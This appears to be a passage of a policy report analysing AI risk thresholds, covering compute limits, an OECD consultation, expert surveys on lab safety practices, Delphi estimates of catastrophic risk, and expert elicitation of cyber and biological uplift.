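Models like B now exist, at least in terms of compute. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took far fewer operations than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the totals include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so they aren't low because part of the training was left out.

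A filter set at 10²⁶ would have missed these models. McCandlish concluded that such a threshold can overlook capable models if regulators use nothing else. He added that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a California law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. This makes the disclosure more credible, because a company has little to gain from inventing evidence for a rule that would burden it more than most of its competitors.

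The disclosure is limited evidence because it comes from one company, which doesn't know how much compute its competitors use, and it covers most but not all of the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A model can also advance the frontier without being dangerous. Still, the participants who predicted that compute thresholds would soon be outdated were right about 10²⁶, which became outdated in two years.

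Compute had already shown signs of becoming a less reliable guide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, a few months before the consultation opened. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that the new methods caused the acceleration, but Hooker had warned that the relationship could shift in this way.

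Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would probably help, but not for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/3ᵗ after t years, which falls below 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. If the compute needed only halved each year, this would take about 3.3 years. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each cut would bring in more small developers.

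David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too low because it could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said this on 30 November and put the compute of leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. McCandlish's disclosure four days later suggests that the gap between the limit and most of the 2026 Claude models is less than tenfold. A threshold that spares every small developer may therefore also spare some of the leading models, which is a serious problem for the argument that a filter protects startups with little loss of safety.

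Compute per model can also stay modest while a company's total compute use grows enormously. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this presumably pays for experiments and running models for customers, which a threshold for individual training runs largely ignores. McCandlish argued that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

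In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another early measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would address the main weakness of compute as a measure, because an efficient training method lowers the loss even if it uses few operations. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss some of the abilities that regulators care about most.

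### Other thresholds and what should follow a breach

Nineteen participants in the OECD consultation suggested capability thresholds, making them the most popular alternative to compute. Thirteen suggested risk thresholds in the strict sense, but one participant objected that there is no known or agreed way to determine the probability of harm.

Fourteen participants wanted thresholds to depend on where people use a system and how many people it reaches. This makes sense for many harms, since the same model might be harmless in a spelling checker and dangerous in the control room of a power station. However, a company can't be sure who will use a model until after its release, and a threshold based on the number of users would never apply to a model that only the company's own staff can use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include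 three models it had not released, the latest of which scored well above the company's best public model.

Eleven participants focused on autonomy, for instance whether a model can replicate without human help. Autonomy thresholds are capability thresholds, and three participants treated self-replication as a red line. Five suggested thresholds for economic impact, emphasizing the value AI adds by automating research and development. McCandlish recommended something similar two years later. Compute per model doesn't capture this value.

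When asked how to set specific thresholds, participants mostly named procedures. Twelve emphasised expert assessment, ten scenario planning, and eight public consultation. Another eight wanted to build on existing frameworks and rules, such as European data protection law. The published summary gives no probability, number of deaths or number of operations that a participant considered the right limit. Some may have proposed one in their comments, but no figure had enough support for the analysts to report it. The expert survey, which used fixed statements instead of open questions, also drew many views on the kind of threshold but hardly any on the level.

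For systems that exceed a threshold, 15 participants wanted continuous monitoring and testing, 13 wanted accountability and liability requirements, and 10 wanted detailed safeguards. Five wanted third parties to evaluate systems through licensing or certification. The summary gives no count for pausing development or withdrawing a model, although the expert survey found at least moderate support for a pause in some cases. This may be because the question asked what requirements to impose on these systems, and people are likely to answer that with conditions for continuing.

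### Asking the public how much risk is acceptable

The consultation can't show what the general public thinks. Even if the OECD had chosen its 45 participants at random, the margin of error for a result of 50% would have been

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) ≈ 15 percentage points.

With 1,000 randomly selected participants, the margin of error would fall to about three percentage points. But a larger sample wouldn't correct for self-selection, because even 10,000 volunteers would be people with an unusual interest in AI thresholds.

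Surveys with representative samples, such as the Australian Survey Assessing Risks from AI, are a much better way to learn about public opinion, but their value for setting a threshold depends on the questions. The four invented questions below all concern AI risk, but only answers to the last would give a level that a regulator could use directly.

| Question | What the answer measures |
| --- | --- |
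| How worried are you that AI will cause a disaster? | Strength of feeling |
| How likely is AI to cause a disaster in the next ten years? | Belief about the size of the risk |
| Should AI be at least as safe as passenger aircraft? | A standard relative to another technology |
| What yearly chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people would you accept in return for better medical treatment? | An acceptable level of risk |

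Survey answers about worry don't show what risk threshold people would want. Suppose a woman is very worried about AI because she thinks a disaster fairly likely, but would accept a considerable risk for a cure for her illness. Her neighbour isn't worried, because he assumes the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but he would be appalled to learn that it was one in a thousand. A poll about worry would make her look more cautious than him, although he would want the stricter limit.

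The comparison with aircraft is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify a unit. Suppose a regulator applied the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit for each kind of catastrophic failure to every hour that a copy of a model runs. If a million copies ran all year, they would run for 8.76 billion hours in total. The limit would then allow almost nine catastrophes a year from each kind of failure, which is presumably not what people mean when they say they want AI to be as safe as flying.

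Asking for a probability avoids this problem, but many people would struggle to say whether they prefer one in a million or one in a hundred million. It might work better to offer them a choice. For example, a survey could describe a medical model that would save 500 lives a year but has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and ask whether a company should be allowed to release it. The accident would kill an average of 0.1 people a year, so anyone who says no must care about something besides the expected number of deaths. Researchers could vary the chance of an accident between respondents to find the point at which most people change their answer.

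The public's lack of technical knowledge matters little for a question like this one, because the researchers supply the probability. Some participants in the expert survey had worried about that lack of knowledge.

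## Expert surveys on safety practices at AI companies

Two groups of researchers asked experts about thresholds as part of a longer list of safety measures that companies could adopt. The first survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), went to 92 experts in April and May 2023, a year before the Seoul summit. It asked how strongly they agreed that "AGI labs" should follow each of 50 practices. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus Microsoft and Meta.

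Fifty-one people (55.4%) responded, 25 of them from these labs. They rated statements on the same scale from −2 to 2 that Schuett later used for the OECD. The median respondent took 11 minutes to rate at least 30 statements, so the answers are quick reactions.

### What respondents agreed to in 2023

On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices. They disagreed in only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings, and every practice had majority support except notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model. The table shows the three practices with the highest scores, the two with the lowest, and two others that relate to thresholds.

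| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agree | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 98% | 1.90 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 1.88 |
| Commission third-party audits before deployment | 98% | 1.80 |
| Pause development on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities | 92% | 1.61 |
| Publish views on AGI risk, including how much risk the lab will take | 86% | 1.37 |
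| Don't deploy models much more capable than any existing model | 57% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 42% | 0.44 |

The three most popular practices (assessing risks, testing for dangerous capabilities and hiring an auditor) give a company information about its model, but the company still has to decide which results would be too dangerous to accept. The statement on pausing concerns that decision, but it didn't define "sufficiently dangerous". One respondent might stop work on a model that gives a biology student useful advice on growing a pathogen, and another only on a model that could guide the student through an entire attack, yet both could strongly agree with the statement. It would even be odd to disagree, since a danger that doesn't justify a pause presumably isn't sufficient.

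Of the statements on the list, the one about models much more capable than existing ones comes closest to setting an actual limit, and it received the second-lowest score. Some respondents may have disagreed with where it set the limit, since a model can be far more capable than its predecessors without being dangerous. Responses to the statement on pausing couldn't show that kind of disagreement because it didn't specify a limit.

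Respondents wanted labs to say how much risk they were willing to take, but Schuett and colleagues didn't ask what that level should be. They also invited the same experts to a workshop on 5 May 2023, where participants listed questions that still needed research, including how to define thresholds and how to adjust them over time.

The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, but they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of practices that already had broad support. This defence is fair for audits, because a company can hire an auditor before anyone has settled what a good audit includes, and the audits can improve later. It is weaker for a threshold, which restricts nobody until somebody decides where to set it.

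A later, more specific question about pausing received less support. Schuett and colleagues asked the OECD's experts whether a company should pause if it exceeded a capability threshold and lacked adequate safeguards, and the score was 0.83, about half the 2023 figure. Different people answered the two questions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

Several companies have since published capability thresholds, which also suggest that the details were the hard part. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that these thresholds "differ substantially", which makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies or verify that a model has crossed a threshold. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds and derives those for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm.

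### Lab employees on pausing

Lab employees' opinions matter most if labs are to pause voluntarily. The mean score for pausing was 1.36 among lab employees and 1.91 among both academics and people from civil society. Schuett and colleagues didn't find this difference statistically significant. It is about 2.4 standard errors, which isn't unusual when comparing responses to 50 statements. Lab employees also gave a lower mean score to notifying a government body before deployment (0.55, against 1.45 for academics).

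The paper nevertheless reports that lab employees agreed with the practices more than academics did overall (1.54 versus 1.16). This doesn't match its table of results by sector, where the mean of the 50 averages is about 1.42 for lab employees and 1.45 for academics. Given this discrepancy, it would be unwise to conclude that people closer to the technology favor restraint more.

### Thresholds among 27 safety measures

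The second group asked about thresholds directly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts to rate 27 measures against four large-scale risks named in the EU AI Act. Half of its authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Of the 303 people contacted, 76 (25%) took part: 29 specialists in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 8 in critical infrastructure.

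One of the measures was "intolerable risk thresholds", under which a third party, such as a regulator or a standards body, would set limits on a model's risk or capabilities. Companies would have to monitor their models against these limits and be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model exceeded one. Participants said how strongly they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce each risk. The last column gives the results for third-party audits before deployment, the measure that most participants included in their ten favourites.

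| Risk | Thresholds: strongly agree | Thresholds: somewhat agree | Thresholds: total | Audits: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety | 50% | 28% | 78% | 87% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 46% | 26% | 72% | 79% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 33% | 21% | 54% | 79% |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | 29% | 22% | 51% | 62% |

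Experts rated thresholds much higher against weapons and attacks on infrastructure than against bias and damage to democracy. This is probably because building a weapon requires particular capabilities, such as designing a pathogen, that evaluators can test for. Damage to democracy may build up from millions of small uses of a model, and no single capability marks the point at which it becomes severe. This fits a suggestion made in the OECD's expert group that thresholds suit risks that rise steeply beyond a certain value.

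All 76 participants rated all four risks, so the 78% for CBRN mostly reflects the views of people who don't specialise in CBRN. The paper doesn't report separate effectiveness ratings from the 12 CBRN specialists.

The measure also combined four ideas in one rating: there should be limits, a third party should set them, companies should monitor their models, and a breach should trigger an immediate halt. Participants who supported limits but thought an immediate halt excessive could not rate the two separately. As in 2023, participants did not have to say where the limits should be.

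### What "technically feasible" meant

Uuk and colleagues report that 97% of experts considered the threshold measure technically feasible. This figure counts everyone who did not choose "not feasible", including those who answered "I don't know". Participants did not rate feasibility separately, but could choose "not feasible" instead of rating a measure's effectiveness if they thought that scientific or technical understanding was too immature to implement it robustly.

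The 3% for thresholds is probably a percentage of ratings rather than of experts. One expert out of 76 is 1.3%, but the paper's chart of "not feasible" answers gives 0.7% for two measures, which is less than one expert. Every figure in the chart fits a total of 300 ratings, as if 75 experts had each rated four risks. If so, the 3% represents nine ratings, which could have come from as few as three experts or as many as nine. Between 88% and 96% of experts would then never have called the measure infeasible. This large majority shows only that few experts objected on technical grounds.

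Companies may be unlikely to adopt a safety measure even if it is technically feasible. Stopping a training run is technically easy, but doing so while a competitor is about to release a better model could cost a company billions of dollars. Participants in the 2023 workshop named several such obstacles. Labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same, and they might race because they expected a less responsible company to get ahead otherwise. Coordination between labs could break competition law, and a lab's records of its risks might be used against it in court.

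Uuk and colleagues asked participants to assume that the law required every measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them, so that the ratings would reflect the value of the measure itself. This is a sensible way to compare measures, but the ratings don't predict what thresholds would achieve under a weak regulator or a voluntary agreement. Less ideal measures may still help. Experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that "pragmatic mitigations" would make harms from AI less severe.

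Even under these assumptions, a company can halt in response to a breach only if it can detect one, and several experts commented that auditors lack standard methods for evaluating models. It may also be too late to halt deployment once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the company can't recall them.

### How the Berkeley report cites the figures

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), states both results more strongly. It reports that 51–78% of the experts agreed on the need for third parties to set thresholds. The percentages match the lowest and highest totals for thresholds in the table above, but those totals show how many experts agreed that the whole package would reduce a given risk. Uuk and colleagues did not ask separately who should set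 thresholds. An expert could have agreed that third-party limits would be effective while believing that limits set by companies would work equally well.

Raman and colleagues also write that almost 97% of experts thought an immediate halt after a breach was "certainly technically feasible". The original figure covers the whole measure, not the halt in particular, and it counts experts who left an option unselected, which does not show that they were certain. Part of the overstatement comes from the original paper, which describes the 97% as experts who thought the measure feasible. The OECD survey is better evidence that experts want outsiders involved in setting thresholds, because its respondents could reject thresholds set by companies alone, and firmly did so.

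### How the researchers found their experts

Recruitment may have raised agreement in both surveys. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues selected people who had worked on AGI safety and governance, and concede that they probably favoured experts they knew. One respondent, Robert Trager, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which conducted the survey. Of the 12 lab employees who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI. Several were safety researchers, whose views on pausing may differ a lot from those of colleagues who build and sell the models.

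People who work on safety have usually already concluded that the risks are serious enough to justify some sacrifice, and engineers who consider the subject overblown were unlikely to be invited. Respondents may also have helped develop the practices they were rating, since many of the 50 statements came from the field's own literature and from discussions with experts.

Schuett and colleagues reply that the field is small and that their 92 invitations reached many of its leading experts. They see the focus on specialists as partly a strength but recommend that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

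Uuk and colleagues recruited 47 of their 76 participants from outside AI safety, but they found people partly through their professional networks and through papers they considered influential. They had also refined their list of measures with the help of AI safety experts at a conference. Only 6 of the roughly 52 people they contacted in industry responded (12%), compared with 29% of those from nonprofits. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may lean towards people who worry about AI.

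Each participant chose, from 27 measures, the ten they thought would work best in combination, and 45% included intolerable risk thresholds. The paper's chart implies that about 16 of the 29 AI safety experts did so (55%), compared with 18 of the other 47 participants (38%). Someone who picked ten measures at random would include thresholds 37% of the time, so the experts from other fields showed no particular preference for them.

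The gap between the two groups is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. Even if it is real, its effect on the total is modest. With AI safety experts as a tenth of the sample instead of 38%, the share choosing thresholds would have been about

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 38% ≈ 40%.

This check can't detect a bias that both groups share, such as a reluctance among sceptics in every field to spend time on a survey about AI risk.

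A narrow sample matters less for questions of fact, such as whether an audit is likely to find a dangerous capability, than for the value judgement of how much danger to accept. Some of the 2023 respondents seem to have had this in mind when the researchers asked what was missing from the list. They suggested that labs should take part in citizens' assemblies on the acceptable level of risk, and that labs should involve the public and civil society groups in deciding it.

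## Delphi panels and estimates of catastrophic risk

The surveys described so far asked experts which rules and safety measures they favoured. In late 2025, Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm they expected from AI, and in June 2026 they published the answers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the panel gave most kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers didn't ask what level of risk the panel would accept, so the estimates don't show whether the experts considered the risk too high.

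### How a Delphi study works

Saeri's team used the Delphi method, which goes back at least to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the same questions alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers remove the names and send everyone a summary of the group's answers, usually with the reasons.
3. Each expert may revise their answers.
4. The organisers repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach a stopping point. This may be a fixed number of rounds, a round in which answers barely change, or a level of agreement chosen in advance.

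Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous professor than it would be in a meeting. Feedback lets people correct a misunderstanding or adopt an argument they had missed.

However, feedback also shows each expert what the others estimated. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and after seeing each other's answers they move to 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 10%. The expert who began at 40% may have learned that an existing safeguard blocks the attack she had in mind, or she may just have disliked being the outlier, and readers can't tell which from the final numbers. The problem is worse when the organisers stop only at a set level of agreement, because they keep showing experts the majority view until enough of them join it.

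### The panel of 272

Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions on AI risk and governance. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 invitations to people in their own database or nominated by colleagues, and 163 recipients (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The researchers acknowledge that such volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts. Only nine panellists said they worked at a frontier AI company.

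The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

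The table shows four of the risks with the highest chance of catastrophe. The yearly figures assume a constant rate.

| Risk | Experts | Chance by 2030, business as usual | Equivalent yearly chance | Chance by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 4.7% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 3.9% | 11% |
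| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 3.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary audits. The drop from 21% to 12% therefore doesn't show what any particular policy would achieve.

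It isn't clear how much the feedback changed these numbers, because Saeri and colleagues report the final distributions but not how far answers moved between rounds, although they have made the data public. The comments show that some people reconsidered. One expert took a graver view of competition after reading the others' comments, while another wrote of a different rating, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The survey form filled in people's earlier answers, so keeping an answer took no effort.

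Dropout can produce convergence too. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If experts who disagreed most with the group were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would be closer together even if nobody had changed their mind.

For the questions on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, the researchers counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of the ratings lay within one point of the median. They set no such standard for the probabilities, so the 10% figures are averages of the panelists' estimates, not a consensus.

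The experts disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. With about 100 experts answering, that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points, which is more than the mean. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low figures and a minority very high ones. The median was probably well below the mean of 21.5%.

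### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, and an outcome could be catastrophic in any of them. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, several countries without power, "authoritarian lock-in" and a global loss of privacy. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 20% may therefore have been thinking of a pandemic or of a series of expensive cyberattacks.

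Some of these outcomes are much worse than others. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 12,000 expected deaths with a loss of about $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to more than $8 trillion, over 80 times the lowest financial loss that counted as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They reasonably argue that they needed a single scale to compare such different risks, but a scale that is good enough for ranking risks may still be too crude for judging whether any of them is acceptable.

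The financial criterion is also rather easy to meet. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. Even so, a few experts argued in their comments that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks already exceed the catastrophic level, which they put at $20 billion a year (presumably $100 billion spread over five years). Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, they would lose $100 billion in total, which would count as a catastrophe even in a future that goes well for most people.

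An expert who reasoned like this could put the chance of catastrophe near 100% without expecting anything most people would call a catastrophe. Only a selection of the comments was published, so we can't tell how many experts reasoned this way. But a few such answers could raise an average considerably. If nine experts said 2% and one said 90%, the mean would be 10.8%.

### Why the figures can't be compared with aviation or added up

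A chance of 10% over five years corresponds to a constant yearly chance of

1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 2.1%.

Yearly chances of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% also give a combined chance of about 10% over five years, and a rising pattern may be more realistic than a constant rate if models keep improving.

Comparing the panel's 2.1% with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is of little use without an agreed unit of exposure for AI. The panel's figure is about 20 million times higher, but it covers everything that AI does in one area of risk, worldwide, for a year, whereas the aviation limit covers one hour of flight and one kind of failure. If the world's airliners fly 100 million hours a year, the limit allows an average of 0.1 catastrophic accidents a year from each kind of failure, or a yearly chance of about 10%. That is higher than 2.1%, although a plane crash kills hundreds of people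 at most, not a million.

The 24 figures also cannot be added together, partly because the categories overlap. A pandemic that someone starts with the help of a model, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more would total at least 210%, which is impossible for a probability.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 largest were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be

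1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If instead every other catastrophe happened only alongside one caused by dangerous capabilities, the joint probability would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this probability, and they warn readers not to infer from the individual figures that a catastrophe is likely.

### From an estimate to a verdict

Judging whether an estimate of 2.1% a year is acceptable requires comparing it with the highest chance of that harm someone would accept. Saeri and colleagues make such a judgement, and the word "intolerable" comes from them as well as from commentators. In a footnote they describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold", but in their discussion they write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The wording changes to "most" frameworks in the conclusion and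 "most established" frameworks on the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The two documents cited in the discussion to support the claim are both about dam safety in the United States.

The verdict is therefore the researchers' inference, not a result of the Delphi study. Many panellists may share it, since many of the paper's more than 180 authors outside the core team served on the panel. But co-authoring a long paper is weak evidence of agreement with one sentence in it.

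The verdict also depends on how reliable the estimates are. The researchers note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. They defend their figures as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but an error of that size would turn 10% into 1%. The platform question they cite is also about a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

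The conclusion about weapons probably holds even if the panel's estimate was far off. If only a hundredth of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks concerned attacks that kill a million people, the yearly chance of such an attack would still be about 0.04%. In the review of other industries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the loosest limit for an accident killing just 1,000 people is one in a million, about 400 times lower.

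This conclusion is much weaker for inequality or power centralisation, because no industry has a limit for these that AI could borrow. Unlike a gradual loss of jobs, a dam failure harms people in a known area, and the dam has an owner who can repair it. Even when harm is measured in deaths, the number alone doesn't determine what people will tolerate. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and governments try to reduce these deaths but accept them because of the benefits of road transport.

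The panel gave the highest responsibility for addressing most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But the researchers asked only who should be responsible for reducing risks, not who should have the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### From a capability to expected harm

The panel estimated the risk from AI in general, so a company can't use the panel's figures to decide which model is too dangerous to release. That decision requires experts to estimate how the risk changes once a model has a particular capability.

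*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from AI-assisted hacking using five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the researchers asked security experts to imagine a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and to estimate a criminal group's chance of creating malware with that model's help.

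The experts started from a chance of 25% without a model. They raised it to 30–35% for the models available in early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the attack changed, a rise from 25% to 40–65% would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6. But this was a small pilot study in which seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was being asked, and the remaining experts still disagreed widely.

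A larger study by the same group, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered nine kinds of attack and measured risk in dollars:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part in two rounds. Between rounds they met online to discuss their estimates, so they had less anonymity than in a classic Delphi study. Full participation could require as many as 50 estimates from each expert for this one attack, each with a range and a reason.

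For the other eight attacks, the researchers had a language model play five security experts. On the ransomware attack, its estimates of probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the factors are multiplied together, so halving the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage cuts the expected loss to an eighth. The humans' overall estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

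The human participants also disagreed among themselves, especially about quantities. One person's estimate was a third of the starting value, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers. The researchers suspect that this person overlooked the starting value. They advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

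The best estimates are for biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

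In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The scenario therefore adds 0.95 percentage points a year without these safeguards and 0.1 points with them. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the lowest number that counts, this comes to 950 and 100 expected deaths a year. Three regulators could accept all of these estimates and still reach different decisions:

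| Highest added yearly risk the regulator tolerates (invented) | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | Allow | Allow |
| 0.5 percentage points | Forbid | Allow |
| 0.05 percentage points | Forbid | Forbid |

Opinions also vary widely around the medians. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a separate survey of 77 forecasters and experts by Parry, Williams and colleagues, again found a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. If a regulator tolerated a 0.1% chance a year, more than half of the respondents would consider the risk too high and at least a quarter would consider it acceptable, even if they all agreed with that limit.

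Experts have also made large errors in both directions. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected no model to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues overestimated how much models would help in a trial where 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Their median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much current ones would help.

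Superforecasters predicted the trial's results best and virologists worst, although the groups were small. In biology, at least, superforecasters may therefore be better than specialists at estimating how much a model helps with a particular step. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* left open whether superforecasters can usefully make such estimates for cyberattacks.

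Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median estimate for the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues suggest that the new information built consensus. This may be right, but people saw the results and the forecasts together, so there is no way to tell how much of the narrowing was conformity.

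No Delphi panel appears to have been asked where a threshold for frontier AI should fall, either as a probability of harm or as a level of capability. Such a study could have two parts, the first on how much a capability adds to the risk and the second on how much added risk is tolerable. Feedback would probably be more useful in the first part. An expert who learns of a safeguard she had overlooked has good reason to lower her estimate, but she has no obvious reason to tolerate twice as many deaths just because most of the panel would.

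## The Berkeley workshops on intolerable risk

Five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, consulted experts at two meetings in late 2024 and proposed numbers that a company could use as thresholds. None of the surveys or Delphi panels described so far produced such numbers. In their final report, Raman and colleagues recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk. For CBRN weapons, they gave numerical cut-offs against which a company could test a model. The numbers are the researchers' own, and it isn't clear how many of the experts agreed with them.

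### Two meetings and two drafts

The researchers held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024 and issued a working paper three days later, so they had probably written most of the draft beforehand. They then collected comments by email and at an online workshop on 16 December. The online workshop had more influence on the paper than the roundtable, and Raman and colleagues credit it and the emailed comments with much of the revision. The final version came out in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit for which companies and governments had promised thresholds.

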